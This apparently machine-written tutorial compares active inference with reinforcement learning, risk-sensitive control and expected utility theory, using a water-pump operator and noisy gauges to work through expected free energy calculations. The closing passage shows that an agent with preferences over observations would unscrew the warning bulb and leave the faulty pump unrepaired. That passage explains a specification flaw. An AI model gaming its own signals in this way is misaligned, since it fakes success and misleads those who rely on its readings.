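# Active inference compared with reinforcement learning, risk-sensitive control and expected utility maximisation

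## What does each framework ask an agent to do?

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that grew out of theoretical neuroscience. It describes agents, animal or artificial, that use a probabilistic model of their surroundings to infer the causes of their sensations and predict the outcomes of each available plan. An agent's goals are represented by a preference distribution, a probability distribution that gives preferred outcomes higher probability. The agent scores each plan by its expected free energy (G), where lower is better.

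Three older theories address much the same problem as active inference. Reinforcement learning, which belongs to both machine learning and psychology, treats behaviour as the pursuit of a numerical reward. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice in economics, ranks gambles by the average utility of their outcomes. Risk-sensitive control, a field of engineering, changes how the average is taken so that a controller can avoid or seek erratic results. All four theories use probabilities and a goal to choose an action, so it is unclear how far they are the same theory in different notation. Some proponents of active inference hold that the other three are special cases of it. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (Kuhn, 2025) names this claim, at least for expected utility theory, and challenges it.

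### The shared setting

Comparing the frameworks requires a common description of the agent's problem, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) defines an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, time steps up to a horizon T, a probability of starting in each state, a reward R(s) for each state, and a transition probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action.

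Suppose an operator looks after a water pump that is either sound or faulty. Each morning she decides whether to run it or repair it that day. Running it earns 10 if it is sound and 2 if it is faulty, and does not change its condition. Repairing it earns 0 and leaves it sound. Her rewards depend on the action as well as the state, but Da Costa and colleagues point out that this makes no real difference, since one can always define a larger state that includes the previous state and action.

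An operator who can open the casing and inspect the pump faces an MDP. If she can see only a warning light on the outside, she faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) credits this idea to Åström (1965). A POMDP adds a finite set of observations and the probability P(o | s) of each observation o in each state s. In this example, the light comes on in 80% of mornings when the pump is faulty and in 20% when it is sound.

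An operator who starts from even odds and sees the light on should, by Bayes' rule, put the chance of a fault at 0.8. If she runs the pump anyway and the light is on again the next morning, the chance rises to 0.94. If the light is off that morning, the chance returns to 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if the light had been off the first morning and on the second, so the order doesn't affect what she should expect from the pump. Her belief is her probability distribution over the hidden states, given what she has seen and done, and it summarises the whole history as long as her model of the pump and the light is correct. A planner can therefore treat the belief as the state of an MDP. This only partly simplifies planning, because even two hidden states allow infinitely many beliefs.

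The word "policy" causes confusion in this literature because it has two meanings. In control theory, a policy is a rule for choosing each action based on the current state or belief. In active inference papers, it often means a fixed list of future actions, which is better called an action sequence.

### Reward, utility and the exponential criterion

Reinforcement learning, in the textbook definition by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto that Sajid and colleagues adopt, means learning which action suits which situation "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

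E[Σ R(s)]

The sum of rewards covers all future time steps, and the average is over the possible outcomes of both chance and the policy. Over an infinite horizon, researchers usually shrink distant rewards by a discount factor to keep the sum finite. They can omit the discount when the horizon is finite. Some reinforcement learning methods learn a model of the transitions and use it to plan, while model-free methods estimate good behaviour directly from experience.

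Each action can affect all later rewards, so total reward is awkward to maximise all at once. Value functions break the problem up by giving each state a value, which is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards under a given policy. The Bellman equation relates each state's value to the values of the states that can follow it. Under the best policy, a state's value is the immediate reward plus the average value of the next state, for the action that makes this sum largest.

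The operator can solve the pump problem by backward induction, which means working from the last decision to the first. On the last day, running a faulty pump earns 2 and repairing it earns 0, so she runs it. A faulty pump is therefore worth 2 on that day, and a sound pump is worth 10. One day earlier, running the faulty pump earns 2 and leaves a pump worth 2, for a total of 4. Repairing it earns 0 but leaves a pump worth 10, so she repairs it. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in a finite-horizon MDP, backward induction always produces a Bellman optimal policy, one that earns the highest expected total reward from every state. They also prove that every Bellman optimal policy satisfies the backward induction relation.

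Expected utility theory can do without the time steps. Its outcomes x may be anything a person cares about, and it scores an action a by

Σ P(x | a) u(x)

where u(x) is the utility of the outcome. Reinforcement learning fits this mould if one counts a whole trajectory as the outcome and its summed reward as the utility. What the economists add is an account of where u comes from. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern asked what a person's preferences among lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) must be like for such a function to exist. They found that four axioms are enough:

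- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in preference, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the person prefers.

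Anyone who satisfies all four axioms chooses as though maximising the expectation of some utility function, whether or not they actually calculate it. Philosophers have argued over the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that completeness holds automatically if a preference is just a disposition to choose, but looks much more doubtful if a preference is a judgement about which option is better. Independence matters most for this comparison, because a score that is not a plain average over outcomes can violate it.

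The theorem fixes u only up to scale and zero point. Suppose the possible prizes are 0, 40 and 100 pounds, with a utility of 0 for the worst and 1 for the best. If a person is indifferent between 40 pounds for sure and a 60% chance of 100 pounds, then 40 pounds has utility 0.6. She therefore prefers the sure 40 pounds to a coin toss for 100, which has expected utility 0.5, even though the toss pays 50 pounds on average. Economists call this risk aversion. Multiplying every utility by 100 and adding 10 makes the comparison 70 against 60, so she still prefers the sure 40 pounds, as she would after any rescaling by a positive factor or shift by a constant. A nonlinear change can reverse her preference, as squaring the utilities does here by making the comparison 0.36 against 0.5.

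Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities to be objective chances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, many later theorists have interpreted them as degrees of belief. In active inference, they are also degrees of belief.

Risk-sensitive control keeps the states, actions and rewards of an MDP and replaces the ordinary average with the exponential criterion:

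(1/θ) log E[exp(θ × reward)]

Here "reward" means the total reward along a trajectory. A negative θ gives poor trajectories extra weight and makes the agent risk-averse, while a positive θ makes it risk-seeking. As θ approaches zero, the criterion approaches expected total reward. Engineers more often write the criterion in terms of costs and minimise it.

### Entropy, KL divergence and the two free energies

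Active inference builds its objectives out of two measures from information theory. Entropy is the average uncertainty of a distribution:

H[P] = −Σ P(x) log P(x)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. KL divergence, after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, measures how far one distribution is from another:

D_KL[Q ‖ P] = Σ Q(x) log(Q(x) / P(x))

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero only when they are equal. The pump operator's belief has an entropy of 0.693 nats at even odds, and 0.500 nats after she sees the light and moves to 0.8 and 0.2. The KL divergence is 0.193 nats from her new belief to her old one and 0.223 nats from the old to the new. Because it depends on the order of the distributions, it is only loosely a distance.

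*Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) describes active inference as minimising two complementary quantities, variational free energy for perception and expected free energy for action. In the paper, a belief is a probability distribution and need not be a conviction. The surprise of an observation o is its negative log probability under the agent's model, −log P(o), whether or not the agent feels surprised.

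An agent with a good model would find its observations unsurprising. To calculate surprise exactly, however, it would have to add up every hidden state that might have produced the observation, which is trivial for one pump and hopeless for a visual scene. Variational free energy gets round the sum. The agent takes a candidate belief Q(s) and computes

F = Σ Q(s) log(Q(s) / P(o, s)) = D_KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)] − log P(o)

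The middle expression uses only the candidate belief and the agent's own model. The right-hand expression shows why minimising F is worthwhile. A KL divergence cannot be negative, so F never falls below surprise. Any change to Q that lowers F also brings Q closer to the correct Bayesian answer.

On the operator's first morning with the light on, the surprise is 0.693 nats, because her model gave the light an even chance. If she ignores the light and keeps her belief at 0.5, her free energy is 0.916. Raising her belief to 0.8 lowers her free energy to 0.693, the minimum. This 0.693 is also the sum of the new belief's complexity, 0.193, which measures how far she moved from her prior belief, and the negative of its accuracy, 0.500, which measures how imperfectly it predicts the light.

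All this deals with observations that have already arrived. For plans, active inference uses expected free energy:

G(plan) = D_KL[predicted outcomes ‖ preferred outcomes] + expected ambiguity

Ambiguity is the uncertainty about observations that would remain even if the hidden state were known, and it is zero in an MDP. Papers differ on whether the outcomes in the KL divergence are states or observations. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) argues that expected free energy, G, is not simply variational free energy, F, extended into the future, because the natural extension of F discourages exploration while G encourages it.

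### Where the frameworks came from

Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that a rational gambler maximises expected utility rather than expected money. Frank Ramsey saw in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more than the order of a person's utilities. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, von Neumann rediscovered this idea and published a simpler version with Morgenstern in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944. They published their proof of the utility theorem in 1947.

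Ernst Zermelo used backward induction on chess in 1913, but Richard Bellman and colleagues developed the general theory of dynamic programming, which centres on the Bellman equation, in the 1950s. Risk-sensitive control followed in the 1970s, when Ronald Howard and James Matheson applied the exponential criterion to Markov decision processes (1972) and David Jacobson applied it to linear systems with Gaussian noise (1973).

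In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) presented active inference as a challenge to reinforcement learning and questioned whether a theory of behaviour needs reward at all. They tested this on the mountain-car problem, in which a car too weak to climb a hill directly must first reverse up the opposite slope to gain momentum. They let a simulated agent experience 16 trials in an artificial environment whose forces carried the car to the summit. Then they removed those forces and let the agent act to make its sensations match what it had learned to expect. The car backed up, gathered speed and parked at the top, although the agent had no reward signal. The researchers still chose the goal, by specifying a distribution of desired states centred on the parking spot and tuning the training environment to produce it. They acknowledged that this distribution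 encodes an implicit cost function.

The 2009 agent acted from moment to moment to reduce its present free energy, without comparing plans. *Active inference and epistemic value* (Friston, Rigoli and colleagues, 2015) introduced expected free energy, which divides a plan's merit into how well it serves the agent's preferences (pragmatic value, which the paper called extrinsic) and how much it teaches the agent about hidden states (epistemic value). The paper presented the result as a generalisation of decisions based on expected utility and on a form of risk-sensitive control.

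### Where the frameworks could part

One possible source of disagreement is how each framework expresses a goal. Rewards and utilities can be any numbers, whereas the probabilities in a preference distribution must add up to one. Sajid and colleagues grant that one can read a reward function as the logarithm of a preference distribution, and vice versa, but add that matching a distribution is still a different aim from maximising a reward. A maximiser tries to spend all its time in the best state, while an agent that matches a distribution spends some time in lesser ones.

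The frameworks also differ in how they value reducing uncertainty. For an operator who maximises expected earnings, checking the warning light is worth only what it adds to her expected later earnings. The exponential criterion also takes account of how widely her earnings might vary. Expected free energy counts the information itself as a benefit. It is an open question at this stage whether counting it changes what a competent planner does or duplicates what good planning already supplies.

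Agents can also differ in how they search for a plan. On Monday the operator might commit to running the pump that day and repairing it on Tuesday. This is open-loop planning, which proceeds as if later observations could not change later actions. She might instead plan to repair the pump on Tuesday only if the light is on. This is closed-loop planning, and it can save her a day's earnings when the light stays off. Two operators with the same goals and beliefs could act differently for this reason alone, so a difference in behaviour between an active inference agent and a reinforcement learning agent is not by itself evidence that their goals differ.

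## How does expected free energy score a plan?

An active inference agent calculates the expected free energy of each available plan, converts the results into probabilities and takes one action. It then repeats the process using its new observation. The water pump example illustrates each step.

### From a belief to an action

The calculation starts from the agent's current belief. On the first morning that the warning light comes on, the operator puts the chance of a fault at 0.8. Suppose her goal concerns only the light, and her preference distribution gives probability 0.8 to seeing it off and 0.2 to seeing it on. She can run the pump today or repair it.

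She first predicts the pump's condition tomorrow. Running it leaves the chance of a fault at 0.8, and repairing it reduces that chance to zero. She then predicts whether the light will be on. The probability is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 if she runs the pump and 0.2 if she repairs it.

The risk term, the KL divergence from predicted to preferred observations, is 0.539 nats for running the pump. It is zero for repairing the pump, because she then expects the light to be on 20% of the time, which matches her preference distribution. Ambiguity is 0.500 nats for both actions, because the light is wrong 20% of the time whatever the pump's condition. Adding risk and ambiguity gives a G of 1.039 nats for running the pump and 0.500 nats for repairing it.

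For a plan that covers several days, the agent scores each day separately and adds up the scores. Millidge and colleagues note that this relies on a simplification, which is to treat the agent's beliefs about different time steps as independent. A softmax function then turns the totals into probabilities:

Q(plan) = exp(−G(plan)) / Σ exp(−G(plan′))

The sum runs over all the plans, and a plan with a lower G has a higher probability. The operator has four plans for the next two days. The two that begin with a repair each have a G of 1.00 and a probability of 34%. Running the pump today and repairing it tomorrow has a G of 1.54 and a probability of 20%, and running it on both days has a G of 2.08 and a probability of 12%.

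The agent carries out only one action before it reconsiders, so it adds up the probabilities of all the plans that begin with the same action. Repairing the pump today gets 68% and running it gets 32%. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) have a simulated agent take the most probable action, but they recommend drawing the action at random from these probabilities when the aim is to model behavioural data.

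The next morning the operator looks at the light, updates her belief by minimising variational free energy, and scores her plans again. The number of plans grows quickly with the horizon. Choosing between two actions each day for 20 days gives 1,048,576 possible sequences, so larger applications use methods such as tree search that examine only some of them.

### Two ways to write the same score

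Let Q(s) and Q(o) be the states and observations that the agent predicts under a plan, C(o) its preference distribution, and Q(s | o) the belief it would hold after observing o. At a single time step, expected free energy is the risk term plus ambiguity:

G = D_KL[Q(o) ‖ C(o)] + Σ Q(s) H[P(o | s)]

Writing out the KL divergence gives −H[Q(o)] − Σ Q(o) log C(o). Substituting this and regrouping the terms gives

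G = −Σ Q(o) log C(o) − (H[Q(o)] − Σ Q(s) H[P(o | s)])

The sum Σ Q(o) log C(o) is the pragmatic value. The bracket is the agent's uncertainty about the coming observation, minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the hidden state. In other words, it measures how closely observation and state are connected. The connection works in both directions, because Bayes' rule makes Q(s) P(o | s) equal to Q(o) Q(s | o). The bracket therefore also equals the amount that the agent expects to learn about the state from the observation:

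Σ Q(o) D_KL[Q(s | o) ‖ Q(s)]

This is the epistemic value. It follows that

G = −pragmatic value − epistemic value

The two forms of G are equal if the preferences are over observations and Q(s | o) is the exact Bayesian posterior. Most agents with realistic models can only approximate that posterior. Millidge and colleagues show that a KL divergence measuring the approximation error must then be added to the pragmatic and epistemic form. The two forms also differ, for another reason, when the preferences are over states.

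### A choice between two gauges

Suppose the pump is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and the operator has time to read only one of two gauges. Each gauge shows green or red, and her preference distribution gives 0.8 to green and 0.2 to red. Gauge A shows green with probability 0.9 if the pump is sound, and red with probability 0.9 if it is faulty. Gauge B is broken and shows green with probability 0.7 whatever the pump's condition.

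She expects gauge A to show green half the time, which gives it a pragmatic value of 0.5 log 0.8 + 0.5 log 0.2 = −0.916. Her uncertainty about the pump is 0.693 nats before she reads this gauge and 0.325 nats afterwards, whichever colour she sees, so the epistemic value is 0.368. Gauge B has a better pragmatic value, 0.7 log 0.8 + 0.3 log 0.2 = −0.639, but she can learn nothing from it. The risk term and ambiguity lead to the same totals by a different route:

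| | Gauge A | Gauge B |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic value | −0.916 | −0.639 |
| Epistemic value | 0.368 | 0 |
| G, from these two values | 0.548 | 0.639 |
| Risk term | 0.223 | 0.028 |
| Ambiguity | 0.325 | 0.611 |
| G, from these two terms | 0.548 | 0.639 |

An operator who minimises G reads gauge A. If she maximised pragmatic value alone she would read the broken gauge, because it shows green more often. (With a repair to decide on tomorrow, she might read gauge A for the sake of that decision, without any epistemic term.)

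The difference in G is so small that a softmax over the two scores gives gauge A a probability of only 52%. If gauge A's accuracy were below about 85.4%, gauge B would have the lower G. Stronger preferences can also reverse the choice. If she gave 0.9 to green and 0.1 to red, G would be 0.836 for gauge A and 0.765 for gauge B, although gauge A would be just as informative as before. One nat of information always offsets one nat of pragmatic value, so the sharpness of the preference distribution determines how much the agent will give up to learn.

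### Is it the free energy of the future?

The usual argument for minimising G starts from variational free energy, which, according to the theory, an agent minimises at every moment. Such an agent would be inconsistent if it expected to follow a plan that raised its free energy later, so it must choose plans that keep future free energy low. The agent doesn't know what it will observe, so it has to average over possible observations, and G is supposed to be this average.

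Millidge and colleagues dispute the last step. They argue that a true extension of variational free energy should keep two of its properties. It should compare the agent's updated belief with its model, and it should never fall below the expected surprise. They construct a quantity that has both and call it the free energy of the future. It differs from G in one place. Let C(o, s) = C(o) Q(s | o) be a version of the agent's model that is biased towards preferred observations. Then

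Free energy of the future = Σ Q(o, s) [log Q(s | o) − log C(o, s)]

G = Σ Q(o, s) [log Q(s) − log C(o, s)]

The free energy of the future contains the belief the agent would hold after the observation, whereas G contains the belief it holds before. The difference between the two quantities is exactly the epistemic value. The agent's tendency to seek information therefore comes from how researchers defined G, not from minimising free energy over time.

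Millidge and colleagues claim that the free energy of the future discourages exploration, because it can be written with information gain as a cost. The claim seems too strong for an agent whose inference is exact. Another term then offsets the cost and leaves only the negative of the pragmatic value, as they confirm in their appendix. The free energy of the future is then 0.916 for gauge A and 0.639 for gauge B. The operator would choose gauge B because she is indifferent to information, not because she wants to avoid it.

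The objection about surprise is harder to answer. Variational free energy is an upper bound on surprise, but with exact inference G is a lower bound on expected surprise. For gauge A, the expected surprise under the preference distribution is 0.916, while G is only 0.548. The more informative the gauge, the further G falls below the surprise it was meant to control. With approximate inference, G is an upper bound only when the approximation error exceeds the information gain.

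None of this makes G a bad objective. Millidge and colleagues accept the practical case for it, that exploration may lead to worse results now but better ones later. They say reinforcement learning researchers justify exploration bonuses the same way.

They also propose a replacement, the free energy of the expected future, which is the KL divergence from the predicted states and observations to the biased model. It has the same epistemic term as G and a simpler rationale, since the agent tries to make its predictions match its preferences. They expect it to serve as a "plug-in replacement" in many agents, but here it would change which gauge the operator reads. With exact inference and the biased model C(o, s), the new objective equals the risk term alone, which is 0.223 for gauge A and 0.028 for gauge B, so the operator would read gauge B, the broken one. The new objective lacks the ambiguity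 penalty that made gauge A the better choice under G.

### A derivation from physics

Other researchers have tried to derive G from physics, starting from the free energy principle. This theory is about systems that maintain a steady state and interact with their surroundings only through a boundary, as an animal does through its skin. Its central claim, as Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, is that the inside of such a system can be interpreted as carrying out approximate Bayesian inference about the outside. They call the theory "influential and controversial" and point out that it takes the existence of the steady state as an axiom.

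In their 2020 synthesis of discrete models, Da Costa and colleagues identified the steady state with the agent's preferences and wrote that the most likely actions of such a system are those that minimise G. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* contains a short proof of a similar result. It divides the world into external states s, observations o and actions a, and gives a probability to every possible history of all three. The agent's "predictions" are the probabilities of external states and observations given a particular sequence of future actions. Its "preferences" are the same probabilities without that condition. The rules of probability then give

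−log P(a) = E[log P(s | a) − log P(s, o)] + E[log P(o | s, a) − log P(a | s, o)]

Here s, o and a stand for whole trajectories, every probability also depends on the past, and the averages are over what the agent predicts for the action sequence a. The first average is G. To remove the second, Da Costa and colleagues assume a "precise agent", whose observations and actions follow with certainty from the trajectory of the external states. Both probabilities in the second average are then 1, so their logarithms are zero. This leaves −log P(a) = G, so the agent is more likely to take action sequences with a lower G.

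Da Costa and colleagues defend the assumption by saying that people, unlike small particles, obey classical mechanics, so a detailed enough description of the surroundings would determine what a person sees and does. They add that this description differs from the person's own model of their surroundings.

The assumption that external states determine every observation also removes ambiguity, because P(o | s) then has no entropy. The proof therefore does not cover noisy gauges, such as those in the example, where the operator chose gauge A because its readings were less ambiguous.

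A further difficulty is that "preferences" here only describe what the agent tends to do and what tends to happen to it. Suppose the operator runs the pump on nine mornings out of ten, purely out of habit. For a precise agent, G is then −log 0.9 = 0.105 for running the pump and −log 0.1 = 2.303 for repairing it. Any other habit would determine G in the same way. The proof therefore shows that a precise agent's behaviour can be described as minimising G. It does not show why an agent with independently chosen preferences, such as 0.8 for green and 0.2 for red, ought to minimise G. Simulations of active inference nearly always use preferences of this second kind, which a researcher writes down in advance.

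### Four formulas that do not always agree

The physics derivation leads to a version of G in which the risk term compares predicted and preferred states instead of observations. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, examined whether the versions in the literature are really the same quantity. They compared four formulas:

- Risk over observations plus ambiguity.
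- Negative pragmatic value minus epistemic value.
- Risk over states plus ambiguity.
- Expected energy minus entropy. The expected energy is the average negative log probability of future states and observations under the agent's preferences, and the entropy is that of the predicted states.

Champion and colleagues prove that the two formulas with preferences over observations are equal, as are the two with preferences over states. The state formulas never give a lower score than the observation formulas and can give a higher one. For gauge A, preferring green with probability 0.8 corresponds to preferring a sound pump with probability 0.875. The risk over states is then 0.413, and adding the ambiguity of 0.325 gives a score of 0.738, compared with 0.548 from the observation formulas. The gap of 0.190 is the average KL divergence between the belief about the pump that the operator would hold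 after a reading and the belief she would hold if she had started from her preferred probabilities for its state.

Millidge and colleagues treated the state version as mathematically equivalent to the others. This is true in general only if the preferences imply the same beliefs after each observation as the agent's own predictions do. Champion and colleagues show that if the preferences and predictions also share an observation model P(o | s), the preferred states must be the same as the predicted ones, so the agent would have nothing left to pursue.

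The shared observation model also restricts what an agent can prefer. Champion and colleagues give the example of observations that report a two-valued state with 60% accuracy, and an agent that prefers the first observation with probability 0.8. Solving a pair of linear equations for the matching preferences over states gives one state a "probability" of 2 and the other −1. In the same way, a gauge with 60% accuracy would show green only 60% of the time even if the pump were certainly sound, so no preference about the pump could produce green 80% of the time. The admissible preferences for green lie between 0.4 and 0.6 with this gauge, and between 0.1 and 0.9 with gauge A. With gauge B, only 0.7 is admissible, as long as the pump's condition is the only hidden state. The operator can still use the observation formulas to score both gauges, but she cannot translate her preferences about gauge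 B's readings into preferences about the pump.

Champion and colleagues leave open whether the choice of formula affects behaviour, but in the gauge example it can. Reading a gauge does not change the pump, so risk over states is the same for both gauges and they differ only in ambiguity. An operator with preferences over the pump's condition would therefore read gauge A whenever its accuracy was above 70%. With her original preferences over the readings, she would read it only if its accuracy was above about 85.4%, so at 80% the two versions of G lead to opposite choices.

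Each definition of G has a drawback. Champion and colleagues find a published justification for risk over states plus ambiguity in a 2022 textbook by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Karl Friston. The justification assumes that the agent will reach its preferred distribution over states at some future time. But the observation formulas are only lower bounds on this G, so an agent that adopts this definition cannot use them instead. If one defines G as risk over observations plus ambiguity, the state formulas follow as upper bounds, and Champion and colleagues count all four formulas as recovered. However, they know of no rigorous justification for this definition. The state formulas may also favour a different plan, because the plan with the lowest upper bound need not have the lowest G.

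All four formulas agree when each observation reveals the state without error. Champion and colleagues discuss a 2023 derivation of G by Friston, Da Costa and others for systems with almost no random fluctuations, where this condition holds. Friston and his co-authors acknowledge that the ambiguity term is redundant in such systems, but they keep it in applications so that an agent will seek out unambiguous situations. Other research recovers G from variational inference by adding correction terms.

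If an agent needs preferences over both states and observations, Champion and colleagues consider it safer to specify the preferences over states, because these are always compatible with the observation model. But they may be hard to specify in practice. When a neural network learns its own hidden states, the designer may not know what those states represent, so it is easier to specify which observations the agent should prefer.

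## How do rewards, utilities and preference distributions encode goals?

An active inference agent needs a preference distribution before it can score a plan. So far we have assumed that the operator's distribution gives 0.8 to a green gauge and 0.2 to a red one. A reinforcement learning problem would instead supply a reward for each colour, and an economist would try to find her utilities. A standard formula converts between these, but it requires a number that neither rewards nor utilities provide.

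### From rewards to probabilities and back

Let R(o) be the reward for an observation o. The usual translation, which Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, uses to compare the two frameworks, makes the preference distribution proportional to an exponential:

C(o) = exp(β × R(o)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(β × R(o′))

Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The inverse temperature β sets how sharply the distribution favours high rewards. Taking logarithms gives the translation in the other direction:

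R(o) = (1/β) log C(o) + constant

A difference in reward corresponds to a ratio of probabilities. If the operator prefers green to red by four to one and β is 1, the reward for green is log 4 ≈ 1.386 higher than the reward for red. If β is 2, the difference is only 0.693. An outcome with a preferred probability of zero would need a reward of minus infinity, so finite rewards give every outcome some probability.

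The translation by itself does not change which plan is best. Under it, the pragmatic value of a plan is

Σ Q(o) log C(o) = β Σ Q(o) R(o) − log Z

The last term is the same for all plans that cover the same number of time steps, so an agent that maximised only pragmatic value would rank those plans by expected reward, whatever the value of β. If translating a reward into a preference distribution changes an agent's choice, the change must come from the rest of expected free energy.

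### Why the scale of a reward starts to matter

An expected utility maximiser makes the same choices whether she counts her earnings in pounds or pence. If she instead exponentiates her earnings to form a preference distribution and minimises expected free energy, G, the unit can change her choices. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, and doubles the log-odds of green over red from log 4 to log 16. The operator's preference distribution changes from 0.8 for green and 0.2 for red to 16/17 and 1/17, or about 0.94 and 0.06.

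G rises from 0.548 to 1.079 for gauge A, which is informative, and from 0.639 to 0.892 for gauge B, which is broken. Gauge B now has the lower G, so she reads it instead of gauge A. An expected utility maximiser who cared only about the colour of the reading would have chosen gauge B both times.

Wei gives the general rule. Dividing G by β shows that the agent maximises

expected reward + (1/β) × epistemic value

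So β determines how much reward a nat of information is worth. If green is worth 1.386 and red nothing, gauge B's expected reward is 0.277 higher than gauge A's, while gauge A offers 0.368 nats of information. The operator reads gauge A only if β is below about 1.33. Wei warns that when β is too low, gathering information may distract an agent from its task.

Doubling a reinforcement learner's rewards but not its exploration bonus would also change what it does. Expected utility maximisation is scale-invariant only when no other terms are added to the objective. An active inference modeller who begins with someone's utilities must therefore also find out how much utility that person would give up for a nat of information.

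### Which distribution supplies the average

Equating utility with log probability can appear to fail a simple test. Suppose a good outcome has a utility of 0.001 and a bad outcome has a utility of 0. A careful plan leads to the good outcome 99% of the time, and a careless plan does so 50% of the time. With β = 1, the preference distribution is nearly even, at 0.50025 and 0.49975. Scoring each plan by Σ C(o) log Q(o) gives −2.31 for the careful plan and −0.69 for the careless plan, so the careless plan scores higher even though its expected utility is lower.

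The error comes from putting the two distributions in the wrong order. Σ C(o) log Q(o) averages over the preferred outcomes and measures how probable the plan makes them. It penalises the careful plan for making the bad outcome rare, because the preference distribution gives that outcome almost half of the probability. Pragmatic value, Σ Q(o) log C(o), averages over the plan's outcomes. The careful plan then scores −0.69266 and the careless plan −0.69315, and the gap of 0.00049 equals the difference in expected utility.

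Expected free energy (G) uses the correct order, but an agent that minimises it would still choose the careless plan. If the agent can see the outcome directly, G equals the KL divergence from predicted to preferred outcomes. This is 0.637 for the careful plan. It is almost zero for the careless plan, because that plan's even odds nearly match the preferences. The careful plan has the lower G only if β is above about 1,300.

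John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, interprets the same average as the length of a message. An efficient code gives probable states of the world shorter descriptions than improbable ones. If the code is based on a model in which a plot of land probably has a house on it, a pile of lumber takes more bits to describe than a finished house, so building the house shortens the description. Wentworth shows that maximising expected utility is equivalent to minimising expected description length under a model proportional to exp(α × utility). This holds for any positive α, so each utility function corresponds to a family of models.

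He then splits the expected length into two parts, which in nats are

−Σ Q(o) log C(o) = H[Q] + D_KL[Q ‖ C]

An expected utility maximiser whose utility is the log probability of outcomes under the preferred model minimises the entropy of outcomes plus their KL divergence from that model. An active inference agent that observes the state minimises only the KL divergence. The entropy term distinguishes the careful plan from the careless one.

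Wentworth also describes a way to remove this difference. Suppose an agent can let either a coin or a die determine an outcome. One can redescribe the world so that the coin toss and the die roll both always happen, and include both results in the outcome. The total entropy is then the same whichever the agent uses, so minimising the KL divergence maximises expected utility. The same redescription would make the careful plan win at any β. One can therefore always turn an expected utility problem into a matching problem, but only by defining the outcomes suitably, and modellers of active inference agents do not normally define them this way.

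localdeity, a commenter on Wentworth's post, objected that optimising need not compress anything much. Suppose the world has 2^100 possible states and someone hates a random quarter of them. Avoiding them only shortens the description from 100 bits to 99.58. But Wentworth measures length with the code for the preferred model, and this length falls in exact proportion to the rise in expected utility. The proportion depends on α, which is arbitrary, so the number of bits saved means nothing by itself.

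### Adding an outcome changes every probability

Suppose the gauges can also read amber, which the operator likes exactly as much as green, but neither gauge will show amber today. If she derives her preference distribution from rewards, it changes from 0.8 for green and 0.2 for red to 4/9 for green, 4/9 for amber and 1/9 for red. The probability of green has almost halved, although she likes green no less. Green is still four times as probable as red, so G rises by the same amount, 0.588, for both gauges, and she still reads gauge A.

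A problem arises when a designer sets the probabilities directly. If he keeps green at 0.8 and divides the remaining 0.2 equally between red and amber, the ratio of green to red becomes eight to one. G is then 0.895 for gauge A and 0.847 for gauge B, so the operator switches to the broken gauge because of a reading she knows she will not see. In expected utility theory, an impossible outcome cannot affect a choice. A designer can avoid the problem by specifying ratios or rewards and normalising last.

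Normalisation fails for some goals with infinitely many outcomes. Daniel Kokotajlo asked Wentworth about agents whose utility has no upper limit, such as one that always wants more paperclips. The sum Z is then infinite, and it would be infinite even if every number of paperclips had a utility of 1, because there are infinitely many numbers. Wentworth proposed leaving the distribution unnormalised and measuring each outcome's description length from a common reference point. Comparisons between outcomes remain finite, but the result is no longer an ordinary probability distribution.

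### Goals that fix a frequency

An agent that can see its outcomes and prefers green with probability 0.8 aims for a plan that gives green exactly that probability. The KL divergence is zero for such a plan and −log 0.8 = 0.223 for a plan that guarantees green. No fixed reward for each colour can express this goal, because expected reward changes at a constant rate as the probability of green rises. The best probability is therefore either 0 or 1, unless all probabilities are equally good. A reward that depends on the agent's beliefs could express the goal, and Wei describes an extension of POMDPs with such rewards.

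G scores the agent's prediction for each day separately, not the frequency of green over many days. Suppose the agent can arrange for green on exactly four days out of five and knows the schedule in advance. The KL divergence is 0.223 on each green day and 1.609 on each red day, so it averages 0.500, which is worse than the 0.223 for green every day. The divergence is zero only if each day's colour is unpredictable, with a probability of 0.8 for green. A preference distribution used in this way therefore favours uncertainty on each occasion, which is not what a manager who wanted an 80:20 mix of products would mean.

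Wei offers a more appealing interpretation, in which the probabilities measure tolerance. A probability of 0.2 for red means that red is acceptable now and then. In an MDP, minimising the KL divergence amounts to maximising expected reward plus 1/β times the entropy of the next state, so β sets how much the agent may vary around the best behaviour.

### Preferences over states and over observations

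A designer must also decide whether the goal concerns the world or the agent's evidence about it. Suppose, as before, that the pump operator puts the chance of a fault at 0.8 and prefers the warning light to be off with probability 0.8. Repairing the pump then has a G of 0.500, all of it from ambiguity. Unscrewing the bulb would guarantee that the light is off, which has no ambiguity and a G of 0.223, all of it from risk. Because this G is lower, she would unscrew the bulb and leave the pump as it is.

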